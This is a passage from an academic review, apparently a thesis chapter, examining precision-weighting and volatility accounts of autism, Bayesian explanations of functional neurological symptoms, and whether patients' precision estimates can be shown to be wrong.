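| Precision of priors is too low | High in stable and changing environments | All expectations have less influence, including lifelong ones |
| Precision of prediction errors is high in every context | High, with little change between environments | Autistic people differ from others mainly when signals are noisy |
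| Sensory precision is too high relative to prior precision | High | Expectations cannot gain influence, even if priors and senses are both imprecise |
| Volatility is too high | Already high in a stable environment, so it rises less in a changing one | Unexpected events cause less surprise |

### How researchers estimate someone's volatility estimate

Researchers infer a participant's volatility estimate from her behaviour in a task whose rules change, rather than asking her for it, because her brain may use an estimate she is unaware of. In the experiment by Lawson and colleagues, a sound helped predict what participants would see next, and the strength of this link varied during the session.

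The next step is to describe how a learner might follow such a link. Lawson and colleagues used a version of the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter with three levels, in which x₁ is the outcome of a trial, x₂ is the strength of the link between sound and picture, and x₃ is volatility:

probability that x₁ = 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−x₂))

x₂ ~ N(previous x₂, e^(κx₃ + ω))

x₃ ~ N(previous x₃, θ)

N(m, v) stands for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. When x₂ is 0, the sound gives no information and each of two possible pictures has a probability of 50%. When x₂ is 1.1, one of them has a probability of 75%. The second line gives how far the link is likely to move from one trial to the next, which increases with volatility. For example, if κ is 1 and ω is −4, the variance of these movements is 0.05 at a volatility of 1 and 0.37 at a volatility of 3. ω sets a baseline that stays constant through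 the task, κ sets how strongly volatility adds to it, and θ sets how much volatility tends to vary.

To fit the filter to one participant, the researchers choose values for the free parameters and run the model on the same sequence of sounds and pictures that she was given. The model calculates how unexpected the picture was on each trial, and a set of equations called the response model converts this into a predicted reaction time. A computer then adjusts the parameters until the predicted reaction times match her real ones as closely as possible. The researchers repeat this for every participant and test whether the fitted values differ between groups.

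Lawson and colleagues fixed κ at 1 and estimated ω, θ and six response-model parameters. They also fitted two simpler learning models and a version of the filter without the volatility level. The full filter fitted best, which is some evidence that participants tracked volatility.

### The 2017 result

The study compared 24 autistic adults with 25 non-autistic adults. Unexpected pictures raised the error rate less in the autistic group (p = 0.003), and the difference accounted for about 12% of the variance that other factors left unexplained. Participants who showed less surprise tended to have more severe symptoms. The Transmitter's *For people with autism, unforeseen events come as no surprise* reports that the least surprised participants had the most difficulty communicating.

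In the fitted models, autistic participants had higher values of θ. Their learning rate for the link between sound and picture changed less between conditions, while their learning rate for volatility changed more. Lawson and colleagues concluded that autistic adults learn too much about volatility when the environment changes and therefore too little from single unexpected events. A picture that breaks the rule would lead them to think that the rule is unstable, so the picture would surprise them less. In the autistic group, the model's estimates of surprise about environmental conditions were also related to pupil size, which Lawson and colleagues interpreted as a stronger response by the noradrenaline system. They had fitted the model to reaction times, so the pupil data are partly independent evidence for it.

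The paper's title claims more than the difference in θ shows. θ controls how readily the volatility estimate changes, and an estimate that changes readily need not be too high on average. Someone with a high θ would take a surprise as strong evidence that the rule had become unstable, but would also take a run of expected pictures as strong evidence that it had settled down. The abstract describes the finding more accurately as a tendency "to overlearn about volatility". Fang and Piray's objection that apparent responses to volatility may partly be responses to noise also applies here, because the filter's equations have no separate parameter for noise.

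Lawson and colleagues also tested 57 people without a diagnosis, who filled in a questionnaire about autistic traits. If autism lies at one end of a continuum, people with stronger traits should have shown the same pattern as autistic people, but more weakly. Error rates had no significant relationship with trait scores (p = 0.42), and Angeletos Chrysaitis considers the main result only partly replicated in this group.

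### Typical updating in autistic children

In *Children on the autism spectrum update their behaviour in response to a volatile environment* (2016), Manning, Kilner and colleagues had already tested whether autistic children adjust their learning rate when an environment becomes less stable. They compared 34 autistic children aged 7 to 14 with 32 non-autistic children of similar age and ability and 19 adults. On each trial, participants chose between a blue and a green chest, one of which held treasure. Flags showed how many coins each chest would pay, and these amounts varied at random. For the first 80 trials, one colour held the treasure 75% of the time. For the next 80, the odds switched between 80:20 and 20:80 every 20 trials.

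Manning and colleagues estimated learning rates using a simple rule with a constant learning rate, rather than a hierarchical filter, and fitted it separately to the stable and changing parts of the game. All three groups learned faster when the odds kept switching. The groups did not differ significantly in their overall learning rate (p = 0.98) or in how much it rose (p = 0.81). On a logarithmic scale, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in this rise between autistic and non-autistic children ran from −0.03 to 0.02. This interval makes a large difference unlikely, which a non-significant result alone would not show.

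The result counts against generally high learning rates, which Manning and colleagues predicted from both weak priors and highly precise prediction errors. It also counts against the inflexibility that Van de Cruys and colleagues proposed. If autistic children overestimated volatility, they should have learned quickly even in the stable part and sped up less afterwards, but they did not. However, the study could not measure θ, because the simple learning rule has no volatility level.

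Earlier studies had found that autistic people were slower to adapt when the rewarded choice changed. In one, by Robic and colleagues, half of the autistic adults chose correctly at least 60% of the time when reward probabilities fluctuated, fewer than in the non-autistic group. Manning and colleagues speculate that the random rewards in their game may have helped the children adapt by stopping them from settling into a fixed habit before the odds changed. They had also told the children that the treasure could move between chests. Other possibilities they suggest are that autistic people may process sensations differently but learn about rewards in the same way as non-autistic people, or that the task was too easy to reveal a difference.

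A recent proposal about teaching depends on whether the adult result extends to children. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) suggests that a child who overlearns about volatility might take a missed reward as evidence that the rule had changed. If so, once the child has learned a skill, teachers would have to reduce the rewards for it gradually. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and notes that most of the evidence comes from adults. The results from children in the pirate game, who did have to learn from rewards, don't support it.

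### Attempts to find the same pattern in adults

Other studies of adults have found unusual responses to changing conditions, but what is unusual differs between studies. In *An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality*, Arthur, Harris and colleagues (2021) had participants play racquetball in virtual reality. Autistic players restricted their swing throughout, while non-autistic players did so only when conditions were volatile. The autistic players' gaze also differed less between expected and unexpected trials. They moved as if the environment were always unstable, as the volatility account predicts. But a cautious swing could have other causes, such as low confidence in one's own movements. The smaller difference in gaze is better evidence of reduced surprise.

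*Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder* (2023) used computational models to estimate what participants believed about volatility. Non-autistic participants came to see the volatile blocks as more changeable than the stable ones. Autistic participants' volatility estimates did not change between blocks, and neither did their learning rates for the events or for volatility. This contradicts the 2017 study, in which autistic adults adjusted their learning about volatility more than others did. Both studies found that learning about the events themselves changed less in autistic adults, but the 2017 study attributes this to a volatility estimate that changes too readily, and the 2023 study to one that hardly changes.

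Task difficulty also seems to matter. In *Prediction learning in adults with autism and its molecular correlates* (2021), a tone predicted a visual rotation 75% of the time, and the rule reversed every 16 to 32 trials. Autistic and non-autistic adults both learned the rule and adapted when it reversed. In an earlier study with the same set-up but a weaker rule of 62.5%, autistic adults learned the rule but did not update after it changed. A reversal is much harder to notice with the weaker rule, because it changes the probability of an outcome by 25 percentage points rather than 50. The experimenters in the 2021 study had also told participants that the rule could change.

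*Predicting emotional valence in autism* (2026), a preregistered study (one whose plan the researchers recorded in advance), split the volatility estimate into tonic volatility, its stable baseline, and phasic volatility, its response from trial to trial. Autistic and non-autistic adults did not differ in tonic volatility. Phasic volatility seemed to have more influence in the autistic group, but the posterior probability was 92.5%, short of the researchers' 95% threshold. If this difference is real, autistic adults do not think the world is generally more changeable than it is, but they react more strongly when it changes. This would fit the 2017 study's finding of a higher θ better than it would fit that study's title.

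The same study cites recent work in which autistic adults reproduced durations. They tended to give sensory information too much weight when updating their expectations for later trials, but not when judging the current duration. Most accounts of autism treat the weight on sensation as a single quantity, but this result suggests that the brain could weight sensation correctly for perception and too heavily for learning.

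According to Angeletos Chrysaitis, no later study has used exactly the same model as the 2017 study, so none of these results is a strict replication. It is also unclear whether trouble with volatility is specific to autism. *Overestimation of volatility in schizophrenia and autism* (Kreis, Biegler and colleagues, 2021) noted that researchers had proposed similar errors about uncertainty for the two conditions but had hardly ever compared them directly. Powers and his colleagues found that beliefs about volatility were slow to change in psychosis, which contrasts with the 2017 result for autistic adults but resembles the 2023 one.

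### What the wider evidence supports

Volatility experiments are a small part of this literature. In *10 years of Bayesian theories of autism* (2023), Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès reviewed 83 studies from 2012 to 2021 that tested autistic people or measured autistic traits. The reviewers examined whether expectations had less influence relative to sensory evidence, as the first three proposals all claim. Of 92 findings from experiments that involved both expectations and sensory evidence, 51% showed no significant difference, 37% showed less influence of expectations, 7% showed more, and the rest had no clear interpretation.

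This tally does not rule out a difference. The studies that compared autistic and non-autistic people had a median of only 44 participants. Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès estimated that the studies of the imbalance had a statistical power of 42%, so more than half would miss a real effect of the size they were looking for. The distribution of the significant p-values also suggested that the positive findings were not all flukes. However, the typical effect was small, and probably smaller than it looked, because many studies did not report the direction of nonsignificant effects. Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès decided against a meta-analysis because the experiments were too different and too few reported the necessary figures.

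Results differed by the kind of expectation. People use the assumption that light comes from above to judge whether a shaded shape bulges or dips, and in one study this affected autistic and non-autistic children equally (p = 0.99). Other lifelong expectations about simple physical features also usually had a normal influence, as did most expectations that experimenters explained to participants. When participants had to pick up a regularity on their own, about half of the findings showed a weaker influence in autistic people. This pattern is hard to reconcile with generally weak priors or generally excessive sensory precision, since either should affect lifelong expectations too. Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès suggest that autistic people may instead have difficulty forming new priors.

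Some experiments in the review suggest that autistic people update more slowly, the opposite of what we would expect if they thought the world was highly volatile. When people compare tones, tones from earlier trials bias their judgement. Lieder and colleagues found that recent tones had less influence on autistic participants, but the overall distribution of tones affected them normally. Someone who thought the environment was volatile should rely more on recent tones than on older ones. In an experiment by Noel and colleagues, non-autistic participants adapted to a change in how often lines of different orientations appeared, but autistic participants kept their old biases.

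Newer work has not settled the question. In his thesis, Angeletos Chrysaitis tested how people learn associations between sounds and images with and without instructions. Autistic traits were unrelated to bias in participants' responses, though there were hints that people with stronger traits were slightly less certain about regularities they had picked up for themselves. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) criticises earlier studies for not measuring the contributions of priors and sensory uncertainty separately. Alotaibi (2026), in *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, still lists as an open question whether autistic people's priors are weak or slow to change, since either could explain rigid behaviour.

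Even when autistic people give expectations less weight, this need not be a mistake. Karvelis and colleagues had 83 people judge the direction of moving dots and, using a model, attributed the weaker biases of people with strong autistic traits to more precise sensory information. If their senses are more precise, they are right to rely on them more. Similarly, someone who has learned less about a regularity should have a less precise prior. She would have trouble learning, but her estimate of the prior's precision could still be accurate.

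### What a wrong volatility estimate would be about

It matters which of the four proposals is right for the argument from wrong estimates to self-representation. If autistic people overestimate the precision of their senses or underestimate that of their priors, they seem to be wrong about how reliable their own signals and beliefs are, whereas an error about volatility is about the environment. For example, a participant who thinks that a sound now predicts the next picture poorly is mistaken about a rule that the experimenter wrote, and that rule would be the same if the participant had never taken part.

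The experimenter controls how often the rule changes and can compare this with the participant's estimate of volatility, so it is unusually clear what would make the estimate correct. But the estimate is about the task, so an error in it is no evidence that the brain misrepresents itself.

The two kinds of error can still be connected. In the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, a higher volatility estimate lowers the precision the system computes for its own predictions. A person who wrongly believed the rule was unstable would therefore also underrate her prediction about the next picture. But this second mistake would follow entirely from the first, so learning the truth about the rule would correct both.

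## How can misplaced precision produce functional symptoms in the body?

Functional disorders involve signals from the patient's own body, whereas participants in the volatility experiments misjudged a rule written by an experimenter. A patient may have leg weakness, a hand tremor, seizures, pain or numbness that no structural disease explains. Edwards, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian account of ‘hysteria’*, proposed that such symptoms arise when the brain gives too much precision to an expectation about the body. The weak-prior model of psychosis instead starts with too little precision at the top of the hierarchy.

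### Symptoms with positive signs

Neurologists look for positive signs of a functional disorder, which are features that structural disease does not produce, because a normal scan is not enough for a diagnosis. In Hoover's sign, for example, a patient with functional leg weakness cannot extend her weak hip properly when she tries, but it extends automatically when she lifts her good leg. A functional tremor often changes its rhythm to match one that the patient taps with another limb, and it tends to fade when she is distracted, whereas the tremor of Parkinson's disease gets worse.

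These patients rarely have a disease that their doctors missed. Edwards and colleagues cite a follow-up of 1,030 patients in which only 0.4% were later diagnosed with a recognised physical disease for their symptoms. Pick and Hotopf (2026), in *Investigating mechanisms and monitoring outcomes in functional neurological disorder*, estimate that the disorder affects 50,000 to 100,000 people in the UK and accounts for up to about 15% of outpatient neurology consultations. Older names for it include hysteria and conversion disorder. The current American diagnostic manual still gives the latter in brackets after the newer name, according to *Exploring the autism and functional neurological disorder association*.

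Patients experience their symptoms as involuntary, but the symptoms use the same muscles and pathways as voluntary movement. Edwards and colleagues concede that feigned symptoms look almost identical to genuine ones to an observer. A theory therefore has to explain both how the symptom arises and why the patient does not feel that they are producing it.

### How an expectation could become a symptom

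Edwards and colleagues start from a theory in which the brain moves a limb by predicting what it will feel like once it has moved, rather than by sending the muscles commands in the ordinary sense. The prediction concerns proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement. While the limb is still, the prediction differs from the incoming signal. Reflexes in the spinal cord can remove this error by moving the limb until the prediction comes true, or the brain can remove it by giving up the prediction. The limb moves if the prediction is more precise than the signal from the still limb, and the brain gives up the prediction if it is less precise.

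In a functional disorder, the faulty expectation is at an intermediate level of the hierarchy. For pain this might be the insula, for touch the secondary sensory cortex, and for movement the supplementary motor area, which helps organise sequences of actions. The level must be high enough to specify a whole pattern, such as a tremor, but Edwards and colleagues place it below the areas that become active when people attend to their own intentions.

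Attention to the body then raises the precision of this expectation. Suppose the brain scores touch from 0 to 10, a patient's faulty expectation is 0, and a touch on her hand produces a signal of 10. If the expectation and the signal both have a precision of 1, the posterior mean is 5. If attention raises the precision of the expectation to 9, the weight on the signal falls to one tenth and the posterior mean to 1, so she feels almost nothing. Her posterior precision also rises from 2 to 10, which makes her more certain of the numbness. When her attention moves elsewhere, the expectation's precision drops and feeling returns. The same mechanism could produce pain if she expects pain.

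Attention usually makes a touch clearer, but Edwards and colleagues argue that attending to a hand can make it numb. This happens only if an expectation of numbness already exists, which attention then strengthens. They offer diagrams but no equation or simulation to show why attention should favour the expectation over the incoming signal. They also derive a test from their account. In healthy people, attending to a touch increases the brain's electrical response to it, and they predict that it will decrease the response in patients with functional loss of feeling.

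The last step explains why the symptom feels involuntary. Attention changes how precise an expectation is without predicting its content, just as someone can watch a doorway without knowing who will come through it. If the intermediate level makes the hand shake, the levels above it receive a precise prediction error about a movement they did not predict. The patient has to explain the movement, and since she did not intend to shake, she concludes that she is ill. Edwards and colleagues count this as a second false inference, because her own attention helped cause the movement.

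They cite their own experiment in support. Healthy people judged that their intention to move came well before the movement, whereas patients with functional tremor judged that the two happened at the same time. These were ordinary voluntary movements, so the patients' sense of intention seems unusual even when the movement is not a symptom.

On this account, asking whether a symptom is voluntary conflates two questions: whether the patient chose her expectation and whether she chose to attend to it. Edwards and colleagues compare the expectation to a delusion, which is not usually considered a choice. A patient may choose to watch her arm without choosing to make it shake. Events can also draw her attention without any choice on her part, and some patients have seizures while relaxing.

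### Where the expectation comes from

Parrott asked why a person develops one delusion and not another. The theory can better answer the similar question of why one patient loses the use of a leg and another has a tremor, because patients often report a physical event shortly before the symptom began. For example, a limb may become paralysed after an injury immobilises it, and seizures may follow the bodily effects of panic. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the brain gives the sensations of such an event too much precision. Since precision acts as a learning rate, the brain learns quickly from these sensations and forms an expectation that is hard to unlearn.

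On this account, the brain therefore first overestimates the precision of a sensation and later overestimates the precision of the expectation that sensation left behind. There is a little evidence for the first error. In the beads task, like patients with delusions, patients with functional movement symptoms tend to decide after fewer draws than other people.

Some patients report no triggering event, and the content of their symptoms may come from general ideas about illness. Patients with functional loss of vision sometimes report a defect that is the same width whether the examiner maps it from near or far. This contradicts the laws of optics, but it may fit how people imagine partial sight loss. Long-lasting neck pain after minor car accidents is much rarer in countries where people have not heard of whiplash. Some patients with functional muscle spasms recover immediately after an injection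 of botulinum toxin, although the toxin takes at least 24 to 48 hours to relax a muscle.

These cases are good evidence that expectations matter, but weaker evidence about precision, because a sham treatment could also work by changing what the patient expects without changing how precisely she expects it.

An expectation can produce a sensation even without a bodily signal to distort. Nerves fire at random to some extent, and a brain with a precise expectation of a touch may mistake this activity for one when it would otherwise treat it as noise. In a laboratory task that Edwards and colleagues describe, experimenters paired a light with a faint touch, and participants then sometimes felt a touch when only the light appeared. The procedure closely resembles the one used for conditioned hallucinations. Among people without a diagnosis, those who reported more bodily symptoms also made more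 false reports of touch.

Edwards and colleagues' 2012 account covered only movement and sensation, not complaints such as palpitations or the symptoms of irritable bowel syndrome. In 2017 Van den Bergh and colleagues extended the approach to bodily symptoms in general. They argued that feeling a symptom is always an inference from expectations and bodily signals. The symptom follows the state of the body closely when the signals are precise, but may have little to do with any disturbance in the organ concerned when the signals are vague and the expectation is strong. This puts symptoms with and without a known disease on one continuum. *The neurobiology of functional neurological disorders characterised by impaired awareness* (2023) applies the 2012 account to patients who lose awareness, and suggests that adversity often shapes the ideas of disease to which their brains give too much precision.

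### Is attention the cause?

Older theories attributed functional symptoms to a loss of attention. Pierre Janet wrote in 1907 that stress narrowed patients' attention until they disregarded signals from part of the body. Later theories of dissociation, a split between conscious control and automatic processes, kept much of this idea. Edwards and colleagues object that symptoms caused by a loss of attention should get worse with distraction. *Virtual reality in functional neurological disorder* (2024) confirms that doctors generally see symptoms worsen when patients focus on the body and improve when something distracts them. The objection is strongest for tremor and weakness. Numbness is harder to test, because asking patients whether they can feel something draws their attention to it.

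Huys and colleagues (2021) found experimentally that patients with functional tremor direct too much attention to the sight of their moving hand. The same focus made movement worse in healthy people and in patients with an organic tremor. This supports a causal role for attention, but the results can be explained without an overly precise expectation of shaking. Huys and colleagues suggest that watching the hand interferes with processes that normally run automatically, as when a skilled player starts to think about her swing.

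Another model shares much of the 2012 account but gives precision no central role. As *Neurobiology of functional (psychogenic) movement disorders* explains, Voon and colleagues propose that an earlier event, such as an injury, establishes a pattern of movement through conditioning, and that emotional arousal helps to fix the pattern in place. They cite unusually strong connections between the supplementary motor area and regions involved in emotion, such as the amygdala, as support. A brain that had learned such a pattern might produce it without any error in its precision estimates.

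One of Voon's imaging studies is hard to reconcile with Edwards and colleagues' theory. In eight patients, an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet was less active during their tremor than when they deliberately imitated it. If involuntary movements create large prediction errors, this area should be more active during the tremor. Edwards and colleagues reply that the area also had weaker connections to sensorimotor regions, so the predictions may never have reached it and no error could arise. This explanation may be right, but it allows the theory to fit both high and low activity.

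### Reported and recorded tremor

If attention brings on a functional tremor, the patient will find it almost every time she checks, and she may come to believe that she shakes all day. Pareés, a co-author of the 2012 account, and her colleagues tested this. Ten people with functional tremor and eight with organic tremor agreed to wear a wrist device that recorded their movements for five days and to keep a diary estimating how long they had shaken. Eight in each group completed the study.

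| Average share of the waking day with tremor | Functional tremor | Organic tremor |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's estimate | 83.5% | 58.0% |
| Wrist recording | 3.9% | 24.8% |

Both groups overestimated their tremor, the patients with functional tremor by a factor of about 21 and the others by a factor of just over two. The participants knew what the device was for, so anyone pretending would have had good reason to shake more while wearing it. Edwards and colleagues therefore think deception is an unlikely explanation.

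Later work makes this result look less general. *Movement Disorders and Smart Wrist Devices* describes a study that followed patients at home for a month. Patients with organic tremor again shook more of the time (30.7%), but those with functional tremor also had a significant amount of recorded tremor. The two groups reported a similar burden of symptoms, and the relationship between reported and recorded tremor did not differ between them. In a 2022 experiment, people with functional tremor, people with organic tremor and healthy controls judged how much their hands shook as they reached for something. The patients with functional tremor did not exaggerate their tremor, compared with measurements of the same movements, any more than the others did, either during the movement or shortly after it.

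Patients and doctors also disagree about the severity of disorders that are not functional. *Discrepancies between patient reported and physician reported severity* (2026) compared 171 patients with functional movement disorders and 294 with other movement disorders. Both groups rated their condition as more severe and more disabling than their doctors did.

These null results suggest that patients can perceive their tremor correctly when it occurs. The large error in the diaries may come from patients generalising from the moments when they checked to the rest of the day, a mistake of sampling or memory that could happen without any error of precision. The results are also compatible with the idea that attention causes the tremor. A patient who is judging her hand is also attending to it, so the hand may really shake at that moment and her report may be accurate.

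### Heartbeats during a held breath

More direct evidence about the precision of bodily signals comes from patients with other diagnoses. *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates* (Smith, Kuplicki and colleagues, 2020) compared interoception, the perception of the body's internal state, in 52 healthy people and 382 patients with depression, anxiety, eating disorders or substance use disorders. The study excluded anyone with a history of neurological disorder, so it did not examine functional weakness, tremor or seizures.

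Smith and colleagues asked participants to close their eyes and press a key whenever they felt their heart beat. In the first minute, participants could guess. In another, they had to press only if they really felt a beat. In the last, they had the same instruction but first took the deepest breath they could and held it for as long as possible. Holding one's breath should make the heartbeat easier to feel, and only about 35% of people seem to perceive it accurately at rest. Participants also tapped along to tones that were easy to hear, which showed how accurately they could press the key. The researchers excluded 19 people who were seen on camera taking their own pulse.

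The researchers divided each minute into intervals just after a heartbeat, when a tap would be correct, and intervals just before the next one, when it would not. Their model has a parameter p for how strongly the participant expects a heartbeat in any interval, and a parameter r for how strongly the bodily signal counts as evidence. They call r interoceptive precision. It is a probability and not an inverse variance, but it plays the same part, because a higher value gives the signal more influence. Bayes' theorem then gives:

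probability of a tap after a heartbeat = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If p is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the signal has no weight, and the participant taps in 30% of intervals whether or not her heart has just beaten. If r rises to 0.7, she taps in 50% of the intervals after a heartbeat and only about 16% of the others. A higher p means she taps more often in all intervals, and a higher r means her taps follow her heartbeats more closely. Some people reliably tap just before each beat, which gives them an r below 0.5, so Smith and colleagues measured precision as the distance of r from 0.5.

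Healthy participants had higher precision than patients while holding their breath, and the patients' precision did not rise from its resting level. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that the groups differed in p. Their analysis accounted for age, sex, body mass, heart rate, medication and performance on the tone task. They described the work as exploratory and planned to check the results in the second half of their sample. *Perceptual insensitivity to the modulation of interoceptive signals* (Smith, Feinstein and colleagues, 2021) also reports that patients' accuracy barely improved while they held their breath. That study used the same three conditions as the first and groups of nearly the same size, so it is probably not an independent replication.

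Patients reported feeling their heartbeat more intensely when they held their breath, but they did not tap in time with it any more accurately. In the largest group, people with both depression and anxiety, the average intensity rating rose from 25 out of 100 in the second heartbeat condition to 41 in the third, the breath-hold. Among healthy people it rose from 18 to 38.

It is less clear that the patients' brains had misjudged the signal. The model's input is the heartbeats recorded by electrocardiogram, treated as if they reached the brain without noise. Noise between the heart and the brain therefore lowers r, and so does giving too little weight to a clear signal. If the patients' signals were noisier, a low weight would have been correct. The study measured how much the heartbeat influenced tapping, but its title goes further by describing this as an estimate that failed to adapt.

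Even if these patients' brains did underestimate the signal, this fault would differ from the one in the 2012 account, where the brain overestimates an expectation. Both faults shift the balance towards expectation, but the difference Smith and colleagues found concerned the signal.

### The evidence in functional patients

*Functional neurological disorder, suggestion and virtual reality* (2026) restates the 2012 account level by level with little change. Putica (2026), in *Functional Neurological Disorder as a Disorder of Sensorimotor Inference Under Stress*, adds a cause for the excessive precision. Putica proposes that chronic or traumatic stress disturbs the body's stress hormones and noradrenaline, and that expectations of bodily failure then override the signals from muscles and joints. This would explain why stress often comes before the disorder. However, a diary study of tremor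 found that negative mood was only weakly related to tremor on the same occasion, and that this relationship was similar in patients with functional and organic tremor. Daily mood is not the same as trauma, so the finding is evidence mainly against the idea that everyday stress drives the tremor from hour to hour.

Edwards and colleagues also predicted that patients would attenuate the sensations of their own movements less than other people, and Weissbach and Pareés report in *Neurophysiology of functional movement disorders* that they do. But Pick and Hotopf reviewed the field in September 2026 and found limited direct evidence for any of the proposed mechanisms, including predictive processing. Most studies measure patients once, in a clinic or scanner, and few measure the symptom and its supposed cause at the same time. To show that precision causes a tremor, researchers would have to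 find that precision rises before the tremor starts and rule out other explanations.

*The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* warns that theories become hard to falsify if researchers infer precision only from the symptoms it is supposed to explain. This criticism could apply to the 2012 account. If a tremor fades with distraction, that is treated as evidence that attention had raised the precision of an expectation, and the raised precision is then used to explain the tremor. Fitting a model to data from a separate task, as Smith and colleagues did with heartbeats, would give an independent estimate of precision.

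### Signals from one's own body

Functional disorders matter for the argument about self-representation because the signals are the patient's own. Of the clinical conditions considered so far, they are the closest to a case of someone wrongly estimating their own state.

A signal from the body is not a mental state. A doctor can measure a heartbeat or the angle of a wrist, and being wrong about either is a mistake about oneself only in the way that being wrong about one's height is. An estimate of how reliably a nerve signals the position of an arm therefore falls well short of what same-order theories require. In the 2012 account, the mistaken precision does belong to a state of the brain, an expectation, but that expectation is about an arm.

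The account also implies that some symptoms are clearer examples of error than others. If a patient expects numbness while someone touches her hand, her expectation is false and her brain is wrong to rely on it. But a patient who expects her hand to shake makes it shake, so her expectation comes true, and its accuracy might even justify high precision. She is mistaken about the cause when she concludes that the shaking comes from a disease rather than from her own expectation and attention.

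Functional cognitive disorder comes closer to a mistake about the mind. Patients have memory or concentration problems that no brain disease explains. *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* reports a suggestion by Bhome and colleagues that the 2012 account could apply here, with an abnormal expectation about one's own cognitive ability instead of about a limb. A woman who expects her memory to fail, although she performs normally on tests, is mistaken about her own mind. Patients with functional movement disorders may also misjudge their own performance, according to *Impaired Metacognition of Voluntary Movement in Functional Movement Disorder*, in which Verrel, Chwolka and colleagues compared 24 patients with 24 healthy people. In the cognitive disorder, however, the mistake that Bhome and colleagues describe is in what the patient expects of her memory, and her expectation would be wrong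 whatever precision her brain gave it.

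## How can a false precision estimate be told from an unusual one?

The patients in the heartbeat study may have been right to give their heartbeats little weight, if the signal was noisy. Many of the experiments on psychosis and autism leave a similar doubt, because they show that two groups weigh evidence differently without establishing which group weighs it correctly. The argument for self-representation starts from the claim that patients' precision estimates are wrong, and a difference between groups is not enough to show that.

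### Two errors with the same result

In the worked example, one system overrated its signal (precision 4, against 1 for the prior) and another underrated its prior (precision 0.25, against 1 for the signal). Both reached the same posterior mean because the ratio of the two precisions was the same. Average judgements identify only this ratio, in the statistical sense that enough data would fix its value. More trials would measure the ratio more accurately but would not reveal either precision on its own.

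Making the signal noisier may not help either. Suppose the experimenter halves the signal's actual precision and both systems halve their estimates of it, one from 4 to 2 and the other from 1 to 0.5. The ratio is now 2 to 1 in both, so both give the signal a weight of two thirds.

Confidence is more informative, because the two systems differ in posterior precision. If asked for a range it was 95% sure of, the system that overrates its signal would answer about 7.1 to 8.9, and the other about 6.2 to 9.8. Posterior precision is the sum of the prior's precision and the signal's, so a researcher who knows it and the ratio of the two can calculate each of them.

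Few of the clinical experiments measure participants' confidence. Manning and colleagues inferred learning rates from children's choices, Lawson and colleagues fitted their model to reaction times, and Smith and colleagues used key taps. But in the conditioned-hallucination task, participants hold the button down longer when they are more confident, and one version of the beads task asks for probability estimates. The study that led healthy people to expect stronger or weaker visual signals also recorded their confidence.

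Reported confidence can distinguish the two errors only if it varies with posterior precision in the same way in patients and controls. This is a substantial assumption because, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, reported confidence can differ from posterior precision. A patient who has learned that other people doubt what she hears might say she is unsure even if her brain has computed a very precise posterior.

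### Optimal inference from a false model

In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) distinguish failures of inference from failures of the generative model on which inference relies. They argue that a patient's inference may be optimal given her model, even though the model suits her environment badly. Similarly, a navigator may run aground because she miscalculates her course or because she calculates it correctly from an outdated chart.

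These failures are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone because of a mathematical result called the complete class theorem. According to *What is value*, the theorem implies that any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and loss function. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. The theorem holds under certain conditions, such as when the number of possible situations is finite.

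The worked example shows what admissibility excludes. Suppose the signal has an actual precision of 1 and the cost of a mistake is the square of the error. Write μ for the true value. Someone who always moves 80% of the way from 0 to the signal has an average cost of

0.64 + 0.04μ²

whereas someone who simply believes the signal has an average cost of 1. The 80% rule does better if the true value is within 3 of zero and worse if it is further away. It is admissible, and it is the best possible rule for someone whose prior has a mean of 0 and a precision of 0.25. By contrast, someone who moves 120% of the way, answering 12 to a signal of 10, has an average cost of

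1.44 + 0.04μ²

which is more than 1 whatever the true value is. No prior could make this rule optimal with these costs.

Some responses are therefore irrational whatever a person believes, provided that we know how much each mistake matters to her. Researchers often do not know this, and if they are free to assume anything about it, every response can count as optimal. For example, a wrong answer is no worse than a right one for someone who does not care whether she is right. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* calls this problem an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches", since any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors and utilities.

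Different combinations of beliefs, preferences and precision can also explain the same behaviour. In an experiment that Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe, participants received an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and could accept it or wait for 80 pence. As they waited, the higher offer became less likely to arrive and they became more likely to lose the one they had. A person who accepts at once may think the higher offer unlikely, care little about the extra money, or have little confidence that any of her plans will succeed. The model represents this lack of confidence as low prior precision on plans of action. Schwartenbeck and colleagues estimated a separate parameter for each explanation and found that people with higher prior precision waited longer.

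*Bayesian inferences about the self* maintains that some inference really is broken, and suggests drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples. In these cases we have evidence of a fault besides the behaviour, such as a known drug or brain damage. But this evidence does not settle how to describe the fault. Adams and colleagues attribute ketamine's effects to a fall in the precision of high-level priors. A drug that blocks a receptor has certainly interfered with the mechanism of inference, but on their account it does so by changing something a modeller would count as part of the patient's model.

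This choice matters little to the argument about self-representation, because a prior and a belief about a signal's precision can both be false even if the person reasons perfectly from them. So we can't tell whether a patient's precision estimates are correct just by showing that her behaviour is optimal under some model, or that it differs from a control's. Schwartenbeck and colleagues write that behaviour looks suboptimal to the extent that a person's model differs from "our beliefs about the true structure of the world". We therefore need evidence that our own beliefs are true before we can call the person's estimate false.

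Schwartenbeck and colleagues also give reasons why a healthy person's model might differ from the truth. A simpler model may generalise better because it does not fit noise, and a dangerous situation may leave no time to build an accurate one. A laboratory task can be so unlike ordinary life that participants have only unsuitable models for it. An estimate that is false in such a task might be correct almost everywhere else.

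### When patients are more accurate

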